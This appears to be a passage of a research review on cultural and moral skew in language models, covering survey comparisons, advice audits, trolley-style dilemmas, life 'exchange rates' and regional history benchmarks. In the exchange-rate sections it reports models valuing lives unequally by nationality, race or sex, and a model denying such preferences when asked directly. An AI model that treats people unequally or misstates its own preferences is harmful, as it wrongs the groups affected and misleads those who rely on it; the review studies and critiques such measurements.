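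The model's answers also made Western and non-Western countries look more alike than they are, while differences within each group stayed the same or grew slightly. Most of this convergence came from five questions on personal morality: homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. Countries differ widely on these in the surveys, but the model's answers clustered around values typical of Western countries, whatever the language.

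Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves about how the model compares with people outside the West. In their results section, they describe the model as stricter. In their discussion, they write that Western populations are more accepting of these acts and that the model's answers were close to those of Westerners, which would make the model more permissive. The second account fits the other studies better.

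The model condemned claiming benefits without entitlement, dodging fares, cheating on taxes and taking bribes in nearly every language. It was stricter on all four than people almost everywhere, so calling this skew Western would be misleading. The evidence on the death penalty, suicide and prostitution is unclear. The results section reports that the model was more permissive on these issues than people outside the West, but the discussion reports no strong or systematic distortion.

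Answers about political violence showed the opposite pattern. People in nearly every country condemn it, but the model often gave answers near the middle of the scale, and its answers varied more between countries than people's do. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model's answer depends on which kind of violence it associates with the phrase. This result comes from a single survey question, so a few poor translations could explain much of it.

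### Estimates of what other people think

A model that gives Western answers to moral questions might still accurately estimate Egyptians' answers. To test this, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the moral values of 48 nations, then compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people (*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*). They used the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2), which gives six scores: care, loyalty, authority, purity and two forms of fairness, equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards according to merit).

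Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate each statement from 1 to 5, and repeated every question ten times. They also tested Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. They adjusted the human sample for age and sex to bring it closer to each country's population.

For Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, the models overestimated the importance people place on morality overall, and especially on care and authority. For countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia, they underestimated it. They also underestimated the importance of equality and purity in most countries, particularly in less Westernized regions. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the research, reports that the models overestimated care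 the most and underestimated purity the most. Across all six scores, the estimates were furthest from people's answers in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa.

Zewail and colleagues call this stereotyping, and they checked whether language or the questionnaire itself could explain it instead. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and asked the models the same questions in the same languages. Even then, the models' estimates for people outside the West were too low. A test based on a different theory of morality, with data from 63 countries, showed the same pattern.

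Part of the difference in overall moral concern could come from how people use rating scales. Some populations may agree more readily with statements of any kind, which would raise their countries' scores. A model that didn't account for this habit would appear to underestimate their moral concern. This habit would not explain why the models were especially inaccurate on purity, though. The main human sample also came from the internet, so it may overrepresent educated and globally connected people. If these people hold more Western views than their neighbors, the models' real errors are larger than the reported ones.

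Mohammadi and colleagues also asked 20 models from 2020 to 2025 to estimate what people in named countries think. Claude 3 Opus's estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the WVS and GPT-4o's had 0.89, whereas an earlier study that the paper cites put GPT-3 at 0.35 to 0.41. OpenAI's o1-mini came last on the WVS, at 0.67, even though it is a reasoning model. Averaged over all the models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones. Results were weakest for Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East, much as in Zewail and colleagues' study.

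Each correlation covers many country-topic pairs, so a model can score fairly well just by reproducing patterns that hold nearly everywhere, such as people condemning bribery more than divorce. In regions where people reject almost every act on the list, answers vary less between topics, so a model can have a lower correlation there without making larger errors. Comparing average errors by region, in points on the survey scale, would show how much of the gap between 0.82 and 0.61 reflects larger errors.

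*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models tend to understate how much moral views differ between countries. For someone using a model to learn about Moroccan opinion, this is a worse problem than bias in the model's own moral answers, because a wrong estimate looks like a fact about Moroccans.

### Models made in China

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's values come from its developer's country, in which case Chinese models should resemble Chinese people. The study used ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model gave its own answers to the MFQ-2 and to the 19 WVS questions on whether acts can be justified, 20 times in each condition. The study compared these answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people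 for the MFQ-2, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people for the WVS.

Haslett and colleagues first rescaled each person's and each model's ratings to have the same average and spread. This removes any general tendency to rate high or low, which complicated Zewail and colleagues' overall scores, and leaves only the pattern of which items a respondent rates higher than others. They then measured how similar these patterns were, with 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

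All 20 models answered the MFQ-2 more like Americans than like Chinese people. The same was true on the WVS for the models that answered enough of the questions to be scored. The average difference in similarity on the WVS was 0.30, and it was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the MFQ-2, the developer's country made no detectable difference when the models answered without an assigned nationality.

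On the MFQ-2, even the Chinese participants' average ratings were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. This could mean that Chinese participants differed more among themselves, in which case almost any set of ratings would match them less well. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that each of the 20 models leaned towards the Americans much more than the Chinese average did.

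About a third of the gap on the MFQ-2 came from the questions about care, which the models and the Americans rated far higher than Chinese participants did. The WVS gap was spread more evenly across questions. Removing the question on homosexuality, the most influential of the 19, reduced the gap by only a tenth. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese participants were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming benefits without being entitled to them. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, even though the Chinese government requires Chinese models to reflect "socialist core values".

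Five of the 20 models refused some of the World Values Survey (WVS) questions every time, so Haslett and colleagues left them out of the main WVS comparison. The five included four well-known systems, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Baidu's Ernie 4.5. The WVS result therefore describes only the models that rated acts such as abortion.

*Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models put values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favor values such as harmony. This is compatible with Haslett and colleagues' result, because Kan and colleagues compared models with each other, whereas Haslett and colleagues compared them with people. A Chinese model may stress harmony more than GPT does and still be nearer to the average American than to the average person in China.

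### Advice on personal dilemmas

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, a career that the user's parents oppose, and an eldest child living abroad. Each prompt ended with "What should I do?" and was written in English or the user's national language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." The models gave their own advice in all 840 answers, with no refusals.

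Two other models rated the advice from 1 (putting family and group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). For each dilemma, Jeripity Venkata picked a related WVS question, converted a country's average answer to the same five-point scale, and subtracted it from the rating of the advice. For example, India's average on a question about gender roles converts to 2.08. If a model's advice to an Indian woman about working after marriage scored 3.9, the gap would be 1.82 points towards individualism.

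The models' advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the surveys predicted. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. Of the ten countries, Nigeria had the largest gap, at 1.85, and India's was 0.82. By topic, the gap was largest for women's careers after marriage and for arranged marriage. On challenging a manager, however, the advice was 0.26 points more deferential than the surveys predicted.

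Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models have learned an outdated stereotype of Japan. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the models gave everyone the same moderately individualist advice. On the converted WVS scale, Nigeria is the most collectivist of the ten countries at 1.94, and Japan is the most individualist at 4.07, well above the United States at 3.52. The same advice would therefore look too individualist for Nigeria and too collectivist for Japan. The advice did change somewhat when users named their country, so both explanations may be partly right. Comparing answers to the same English prompts with and without a mention of Japan would help separate them.

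The size of the gaps depends on the hard-to-defend assumption that a score of 3 for a piece of advice means the same as a score of 3 for a national attitude. For instance, the advice on arranged marriage was compared with attitudes to divorce, but someone can disapprove of divorce without wanting parents to choose the spouse. The two models that rated the advice also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58. The differences between the three assistants are more trustworthy than the absolute figures, because all three answered the same dilemmas and their advice was converted to scores in the same way.

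The audit is still closer to ordinary use than the questionnaires, which Song and colleagues found to be a weak guide to a model's replies. In an Anthropic analysis of 308,000 real conversations, cited by Jeripity Venkata, Claude expressed values, with an emphasis on personal autonomy, in about 35% of exchanges. That figure does not show whether users in Lagos and Boston get different advice, or whether they would want different advice.

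### Groups within a country

Santurkar and colleagues' 2023 study, an early attempt to go beyond national averages, compared models' own answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 groups defined by characteristics such as age, education, income, religion and party. Overall, the models' answers differed from Americans' about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' views on climate change differ from each other. The groups the models matched worst included widowed people and people aged 65 and over. Which groups they matched best depended partly on whether a model had been post-trained.

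Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) made a similar comparison for Europe with newer models in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They used the European Social Survey from 2023 and 2024, which had 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. Its questions cover trust, politics, climate change, gay and lesbian rights and personal values. Ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large, gave their own answers to each question 20 times in English. The researchers kept each model's most common answer and left out eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of which were on more controversial topics or about particular institutions.

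They compared each model with every individual respondent. For one question, the score is

1 − |p − m| / R

where p is the person's answer, m is the model's answer and R is the number of options. A person's overall score is the average over all questions. On an 11-point question, two answers that are one step apart score 0.91.

The average score ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7, but these averages are a poor measure of which model's values are most representative. The two models with the highest averages, Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, also tended to choose the midpoint of the scale, which is never more than half the scale away from anyone's answer. Differences between groups, measured against the same model's average, are more informative, and they were broadly similar across the ten models.

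| Groups compared | Difference in average score | Roughly, in points on an 11-point question |
|---|---|---|
| People in Sweden and in Bulgaria | 0.090 | 1.0 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.6 |
| People who find their household income most and least comfortable | 0.039 | 0.4 |
| Women and men | 0.010 | 0.1 |

In each row, the models' answers were closer to those of the group named first. Among countries, they matched Sweden's answers best and Bulgaria's worst. The match was generally good for Scandinavia and central Europe, and poor for several Balkan and Baltic countries.

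The models' answers were closer to those of people with more schooling, with a noticeable jump from master's degrees to doctorates. They were also closer to those of white-collar workers, people who had grown up without money problems, less religious people and people interested in politics. By place of residence, however, the closest match was with people living on farms or in the open countryside, not in cities.

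The results for age were less consistent. On average, the models matched the youngest and oldest generations worst, but which age group a model resembled depended mostly on the model. The poor match for older Americans in 2023 is therefore not a reliable guide to current models.

#### How much country and social position explain

Wightman and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in people's scores they could predict from country and social background. Country alone accounted for 7.3% of the variation for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. The 15 social characteristics together, including education, income, religion and age, accounted for at most about as much as country. Using both was clearly better, and the best predictions accounted for 27.8% to 42.8%, depending on the model. Even then, more than half of the variation was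 between people with the same predicted score.

The study gives one figure for all the social characteristics combined, so readers have to judge the separate contribution of education or religion from the differences between groups. Religious differences overlap with national ones. Bulgaria is mostly Orthodox and Sweden is historically Protestant, and Orthodox Christians were among the groups that the models matched worst. Some of the religious difference may therefore be a difference between countries, or the reverse.

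Differences in social makeup, such as the shares of graduates and churchgoers, explain little of the variation between countries. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had approximately the same social mix, the spread between countries hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.032 to 0.029. Letting the effects of social position vary by country improved the predictions only moderately, which suggests that the models' answers are closer to those of educated and well-off people in much the same way across Europe.

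The relative importance of country and social position depended on the questions. In 21 of them, the survey describes a person with a certain value, such as wanting to be rich, and asks how similar the respondent is to that person. On these more abstract questions, country mattered much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium, and social position mattered more than country. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception. A model's answers might therefore match a Bulgarian's on basic values but differ from hers on adoption by gay couples.

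As with the early American results, part of the pattern could reflect how people use the scale rather than what they think, since some groups choose its ends more often and so land further from a model that gives moderate answers. Wightman and colleagues tested for this and concluded that it does not explain their main findings, although it may contribute to the results for the two models that favored the midpoint. They suggest that the religious differences, and perhaps those between women and men, come partly from questions on gender equality and gay rights, which most models refused to answer or answered in favor of equal rights.

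### Does English training text explain it?

The usual explanation is that models pick up the values of English speakers because they learn mostly from English text. This is plausible, given how much of the web and of the known training collections is in English, but a simple version of it makes two predictions that fit the evidence poorly. One is that a model should answer more like Mexicans when asked in Spanish, and the other is that models from countries with their own large body of text should give less American answers.

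Atari's team repeated their study with newer models and with questions in Spanish, and the results hardly changed, according to *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026). Zewail and colleagues still found a Western skew when they tested in local languages, as did Vicario and colleagues when they asked questions in dozens of languages. In Haslett and colleagues' study, matching the language of the questions to the participants' nationality raised the similarity by about 0.04 on the WVS and 0.02 on the MFQ-2, a small shift compared with the gap between Americans and Chinese.

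The prompt language sometimes shifts answers in an unexpected direction. Aksoy (2024) gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, and Haslett and colleagues note that the models rated purity higher in Western languages than in Chinese or Japanese. This is surprising if a language brings out its speakers' values, because unusually low purity ratings are part of what makes models look Western. In the advice audit, Claude became slightly more group-minded when users wrote in their own language, Gemini became slightly more individualist, and GPT-5.4 showed no clear effect. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared Google and OpenAI models with WVS data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and found no consistent relationship between language ability and cultural match.

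English use doesn't explain which countries rank at the top and bottom well either. Uruguay is Spanish-speaking, yet it was as close to GPT as the United States was. Nigeria had the largest gap of any country in Jeripity Venkata's audit, even though all the Nigerian prompts were in English and so were more than half of the WVS interviews there.

English text could still be a cause. A model could learn its values mainly from English and express them in every language, which would explain why changing the language of a question affects the answers so little. Chinese models could give American-like answers for the same reason if their developers also train on large amounts of English. They may also have learned directly from American models. Haslett and colleagues mention OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek trained on the output of GPT models. Neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI publishes its training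 data, so outsiders can't check how much English text and American models' output each contributed.

Who wrote the text may matter more than what language it is in. Rich, educated people with good internet access write more of what developers collect, which would help explain both the ranking of countries and the class differences within Europe. *Implicit bias in digital health* similarly found that models represented health attitudes more accurately for internet users and for people with more education and income. In the European data, however, people who spend little or no time online matched the models better than average, as did those who spend the most. Differences in who writes web text don't obviously explain this.

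Post-training is the main alternative explanation. Developers everywhere train assistants to be helpful and harmless, and Haslett and colleagues point out that avoiding harm is close to what the MFQ-2 calls care, the value that contributed most to the models' resemblance to Americans. A Chinese company that trained its model this way could end up with one that gives American-like moral answers without using much American text. Some of the skew may be intentional, as when a developer decides that its model should support equal rights in every country.

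Comparing finished models' answers with survey responses cannot separate these causes, because each model has already been through every stage of training. To find out which stage matters, researchers have to compare the same model before and after post-training, or alter the training text and see whether the answers change.

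## Forced choices about whose life to save

Researchers test whether a model treats groups of people differently by making it choose who lives or dies, for example by asking it to save either ten Germans or ten Brazilians. A model that treats the groups alike should pick each about half the time, so a clear departure from that split indicates a preference. Survey comparisons can show that a model's moral answers resemble those of Swedes more than those of Bulgarians, but not whether the model would treat a Swede and a Bulgarian differently.

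A bias test can compare a model's choices with equal treatment or with the choices people make in the same dilemma, and these two standards can conflict. If most people would save an executive rather than a homeless person, a model that copies them matches human choices but violates equal treatment.

### The Moral Machine in 107 languages

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and participants decide which of two groups it should spare. They made about 40 million decisions in 233 countries.

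Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, put text versions of these dilemmas to 19 models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama. The dilemmas tested six preferences: humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over those of low status. The researchers wrote 460 scenarios, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate and presented each with its two options in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts. To discourage refusals, they ended each prompt with the beginning of an answer, "it should save...", for the model to complete.

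This gives six numbers for each model, one per preference, from 0 (never spares the first-named group) to 1 (always does). Jin and colleagues compared them with the same six numbers for people in 130 countries, using a misalignment score:

M = √[(h₁ − m₁)² + ... + (h₆ − m₆)²]

h is the human figure and m is the model's. The score runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. For example, a hypothetical model that differs from people by 0.1 on five preferences and by 0.5 on gender scores √0.30, or about 0.55, mostly because of gender.

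Only three models scored below 0.6, all of them versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. GPT-4o-mini's choices differed most from people's, largely because its choices were all-or-nothing. For instance, it always saved humans over pets, while people sometimes saved the pet. The models that matched people least also tended to favor women, the young and those of high status more strongly than people did.

As with the survey scores, random answers can do well on this measure. If 70% of people would spare the young, a model that chooses at random is closer to them than one that always spares the young. A model that chooses at random can never score worse than 1.22 overall, so a high score may reflect always choosing the same way as much as unusual values.

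The models did not match people better in widely spoken languages. For Llama 3.1 70B, the score was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, but 0.37 in Luxembourgish. The surveys did find a Western skew, but they covered topics such as divorce and euthanasia, which are very different from these dilemmas. Language is also a rough stand-in for country, since the same Spanish answers represent both Spain and Mexico.

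*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models' choices are closer to human choices, following a power law. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was among the three closest models in Jin and colleagues' study.

Newer models are harder to test because they refuse more often. GPT-3 declined 12.1% of the dilemmas, and Jin and colleagues report that the rate rose significantly in later models. Those models would choose between humans and animals but avoided choosing by gender. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) also found that models frequently refused. When Jin and colleagues used a technique that suppresses refusals in four open models, the models' choices moved closer to people's. Some of the original mismatch may have come from training models to refuse,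 rather than from how they weigh lives.

### From choices to exchange rates

Unlike the Moral Machine tests, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) varied nationality and religion. It also varied the number of people on each side to estimate how many lives from one group a model would trade for one from another. The prompt gives two outcomes, asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and tells the model to reply only "A" or "B". A typical outcome is that a certain number of people from Japan are saved from terminal illness. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they averaged the answers over both orders of the outcomes.

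A model may give different answers to the same question, so the researchers fitted a random utility model. It treats the value of each outcome as a number that varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance of preferring outcome x to outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. If the means are equal, the probability is 0.5. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and the combined spread (the square root) is 0.6, the gap is one unit and the model should pick x about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and spreads that best reproduce all the observed choices. Large models' choices fit this scheme well. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x.

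To get an exchange rate, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each group that relates the mean utility to the number of people saved, N:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Because ln(1) is 0, the constant b is the utility of saving one person. The constant a sets how quickly utility grows with the number saved. The exchange rate comes from the numbers at which two groups' curves have equal utility.

Suppose, using invented values, that a is 0.5 for both countries and b is 1.0 for country A and 0.2 for country B. Saving one person from A then has a utility of 0.5 ln(1) + 1.0 = 1.0. Saving N people from B has the same utility when 0.5 ln(N) + 0.2 = 1.0, so ln(N) is 1.6 and N is about 5. A paper would report that the model trades five lives from B for one from A.

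If a were 0.25 instead, the same calculation would give ln(N) = 3.2 and a rate of about 25 to 1. Yet in a choice between one person from A and one from B, with a combined spread of 1, the model would save the person from A 79% of the time with either value of a. A very large exchange rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favors one group, or that it favors the group modestly and its choices depend little on the number of people saved.

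Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly 10 American lives. The countries ranked, from most to least valued, as Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The choices also implied that one atheist life was worth roughly 10 Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues describe these rates as evidence of "deeply ingrained biases" and note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

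The order in which models favor nationalities when choosing whose life to save is almost the reverse of the order in the surveys, where their answers were closest to those of people in rich Western countries. The two findings are compatible because a model can share Americans' opinions without favoring American lives. Some Americans themselves think people in poorer countries should get priority.

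### Allowing the lives to be equal

Khan and colleagues suspected that the model ranked lives by nationality because it had no way to call them equal. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of the same 11 countries on two rating scales, repeating each comparison three times in both directions. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favored some countries over others, as in the original study. On a five-point scale with a "no preference" option, it chose that option in every comparison.

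This is strong evidence against the unqualified claim that GPT-4o values Nigerians more than Americans. But it covers only one model and only nationality. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so the sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable.

A possible reply is that models can already express indifference in a forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. In both orders, it took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. This suggests that GPT-4o marks a tie by always answering "A", which becomes an even split when averaged over both orders. On this view, if GPT-4o were indifferent between nationalities, its exchange rates should have been near 1 even without a neutral option.

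Both results could be right. GPT-4o may favor some countries when it has to name one, and may still choose equality whenever the prompt offers it. Choosing the neutral option doesn't prove that the model has no preference, because "no preference" is the obviously acceptable answer, and a model trained to give acceptable answers would choose it whether or not it favored some countries.

#### What the question leaves out

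Under the original wording, a model picks the better of two states of the world but isn't told that the people in the other option will die. It could treat the options as two pieces of news. Someone who values all six patients equally may still be less pleased to hear that five recovered in a country with excellent hospitals than that one recovered where treatment is scarce.

A critic reran the released code with options that also stated who would die. With the original wording, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as about 6.2 American lives. When the options stated the deaths, that number fell to 1.7, and the ratio between Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4. GPT-4o still ranked Nigeria above Japan and Japan above the United States, but most of the effect disappeared.

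The paper's first author replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities should be expected to differ. The team had also tried adding that the patients "would otherwise die", which changed the rates little. But the first author agreed that the models have no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1. Khan and colleagues also tested asking for reasons, but they used job applicants' cover letters, so their test isn't direct evidence about choices between lives.

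Mazeika and colleagues did test other variations. They translated the questions into six more languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabeled the options and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. GPT-4o's utilities for a range of outcomes correlated strongly across all of these variations. However, none of them let the model choose a tie, and utilities for many outcomes can correlate strongly even when an exchange rate changes a lot, because the rate depends exponentially on small gaps between curves.

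### Newer models

In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (October 2025), the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium ran Mazeika and colleagues' code on newer models. The blogger has strong political opinions about the results but reports the method and its gaps in some detail. To save money, the blogger had the models answer with a single letter and no reasoning. The models again had no option to call the lives equal.

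GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities was atypical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued Nigerians, its top nationality, only 33% more than the French, its bottom one. GPT-5 was almost even-handed across countries, although the blogger measured this with deaths instead of lives saved.

The gaps by race were much larger. GPT-5 valued white lives at about a twentieth of the lives of other groups, and it treated those other groups almost equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued white lives at an eighth of Black lives. Chinese models such as DeepSeek V3.1 were much like GPT-5. Most models also favored women over men. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man's life at about two thirds of a woman's, while GPT-5 Nano valued one woman's life as much as 12 men's. Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that treated both races and sexes roughly equally.

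These figures also depended on what was measured. When arctotherium asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about years of healthy life instead of cures, white people counted for about half as much as others, a far smaller gap. When asked about deaths, the model ranked Middle Eastern lives below white ones, though many of those answers were unusable. GPT-5 Nano's fitted utilities even implied that Chinese deaths were good, which looks more like a measurement failure in a small model than a value the model holds.

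GPT-4o is not the only model that tends to favor some groups in forced choices, but the rates for the newer models are open to the same objections as the original rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked fair when the labels were nationalities and unfair when they were races, so a result for one kind of label is weak evidence about another.

The *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, from the Center for AI Safety, which was behind much of the original study, applies a related method to more recent models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The models choose which of two countries they trust more to be a force for good, or whose growing influence they would welcome more. They give a brief reason before choosing, and each pair appears in both orders. These questions are about governments and influence rather than lives, so a model could rank some countries above others while valuing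 their people equally. The scoring also drops refusals, so the ranking for a model that declined most comparisons would be based on the few it answered.

### What a forced choice reveals about an assistant

An assistant asked whether Nigerians matter more than Americans will probably say that all lives matter equally, or decline to rank them. A forced choice rules out both responses and records which option the model picks. The result describes the model under a restriction that most users never impose. Calling it the model's true opinion assumes that the unrestricted answer is less genuine.

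Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that fitted utilities predict more than single-letter answers. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would rescue from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Both kinds of answer are hypothetical, so this doesn't show that a model would sacrifice ten people to save one in a situation it took to be real, where the prompt would contain far more detail than a nationality and a number.

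The restriction is realistic in some software, however. A company might use a model to sort requests for aid and accept only "A" or "B" as output, with nobody reading its reasons. A preference that disappears when the model can declare a tie could then still decide who gets help first. The most relevant test would use the system's actual prompts, change only the applicants' nationality, race or sex, and count how often the decision changes. Adding a "no difference" option might remove much of the problem if the company has a fair way to break ties.

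The same approach suits everyday moral questions, which rarely involve choosing who dies. A researcher could ask an assistant whether a man was wrong to report his neighbor to the police, vary only the neighbor's religion or ethnicity, and compare the verdicts. The assistant would have less reason to refuse because it would not have to rank anyone. A consistent difference between the verdicts would be direct evidence of unequal treatment.

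## Accuracy and coverage: whose history the models know and mention

Even on historical facts, a model's answers can fail a reader in Mali or Poland in three ways. They may contain false claims about the country's history. The model may lack information about an event, and so deny it or describe a different one. Or the answers may all be true but concern the same few countries, which a test of accuracy won't detect.

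### Accuracy by region and period

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on the Seshat Global History Databank, which records about 36,000 facts on more than 600 past societies, mostly from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Each question names a society, a period and a characteristic such as writing. The model has to say whether the characteristic was present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent, where "inferred" means that historians have only indirect evidence.

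"Present" is the right answer to 47% of the questions, so a model that always chose it would score 47% on plain accuracy. Hauser and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct replies across the four possible answers. A model that always answers "present" gets 100% on one answer and 0% on the other three, for an average of 25%, the same as random guessing.

The scores ranged from 33.6% for the smallest Llama model to 46.0% for GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 95.8% on a multiple-choice test of high-school world history. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a page with the models' individual responses, reports an ordinary accuracy of 53% for GPT-4 Turbo, only six points higher than always answering "present" would achieve.

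GPT-4 Turbo scored lowest on Oceania (38.0%) and Sub-Saharan Africa (42.6%), and highest on Latin America (49.2%). Europe ranked sixth of the eight regions, at 44.4%. By period, the model scored 55.3% on 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7% on 1500 to 2000 CE, although people have written far more about the recent past. One likely reason is that general knowledge is enough to answer more of the questions about prehistory. Someone who has never heard of a particular Neolithic village can still rule out law courts and gunpowder, but a question about a kingdom in 1700 requires specific knowledge of that kingdom.

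Questions about different regions may also differ in difficulty, which makes regional scores hard to compare. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the open model Velvet-14B correctly answered 66% of the questions about Africa and 59% of those about Europe, but the African questions may just have been easier. Seshat's researchers also worked mostly from English-language scholarship, so the answer key may be less complete for regions whose historians write in other languages.

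### How far newer models have closed the gap

There is little direct evidence of progress on the Seshat questions. Stanford AIMS Lab lists only the original seven models, and *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review, found no systematic evaluation of reasoning models such as o3 on historical tasks. In other tests, the best models now show extensive knowledge of history, but regional gaps remain.

In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the history papers from Poland's school-leaving exams for 2023 to 2025, in Polish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while the students' average was 44.1%. On the short-answer questions, almost every model did better on world history than on Polish history. The gap was negligible for the top two models and 2.3 to 10.8 points for the other six. Grok 4, for instance, got 97.6% on world history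 and 91.7% on Polish history.

The exam papers and their answers are online, so the models may have seen them in training. Trzoss and colleagues doubt that memorization explains the results, because the models did worst on questions that required specific knowledge of communist Poland, even though those answers were online too. The essay marks are a weaker measure of historical skill, because essays averaged 14.68 points out of 15 when they took the wrong side of an argument and 14.69 when they took the right side.

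Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history benchmarks and found that scores fall sharply from Western to global topics and from multiple-choice to open questions. Hutchinson concludes that historical reasoning is beyond current frontier models. The Polish results suggest this is too pessimistic, at least for school-level history, since the exam includes many open questions that require interpreting sources.

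Current models still have large gaps on harder regional questions. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tests regional knowledge, including history, in English and the local language. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered between 68% and 79% of the region-specific questions correctly, depending on the model and language. In a narrower set of questions more closely tied to a region, 23 models as a group did no better than guessing in either language on 13.6% of the questions overall and 37.5% of those for Qatar. Some of these questions may be faulty, but probably not all.

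*ListQA* (2026), which tests models on listing facts drawn from Wikipedia, found that models of every family and size did best on questions about the Americas and Europe and worst on questions about Africa and Asia. Because 78% of the questions are about North America, a model could improve its overall score considerably without learning anything about Africa.

### The same question in two languages

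A model that gives the right answer in one language may give a wrong one in another. *Évaluation des capacités de réponse de larges modèles de langage* (2024), a French test of ten models on historians' questions, found that the models handled French less well and gave inconsistent answers. The problem persists in newer models. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered between 16% and 18% of the region-specific questions correctly in one language but not the other.

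Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, studied a case where such differences matter politically. They randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of armed conflicts. They asked GPT-3.5 how many people each strike had killed, repeating the question 50 times in each side's language.

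The estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with margins of 11 and 12 points. These averages leave out evasive answers, in which the model denied that the strike had happened or described another event. Such answers were more common in the attacker's language, and counting them as zero deaths raises the average gap to more than 50%. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in a check of ten strikes from each conflict. The newer models in *INCLUDE-2.0* may behave differently on this topic.

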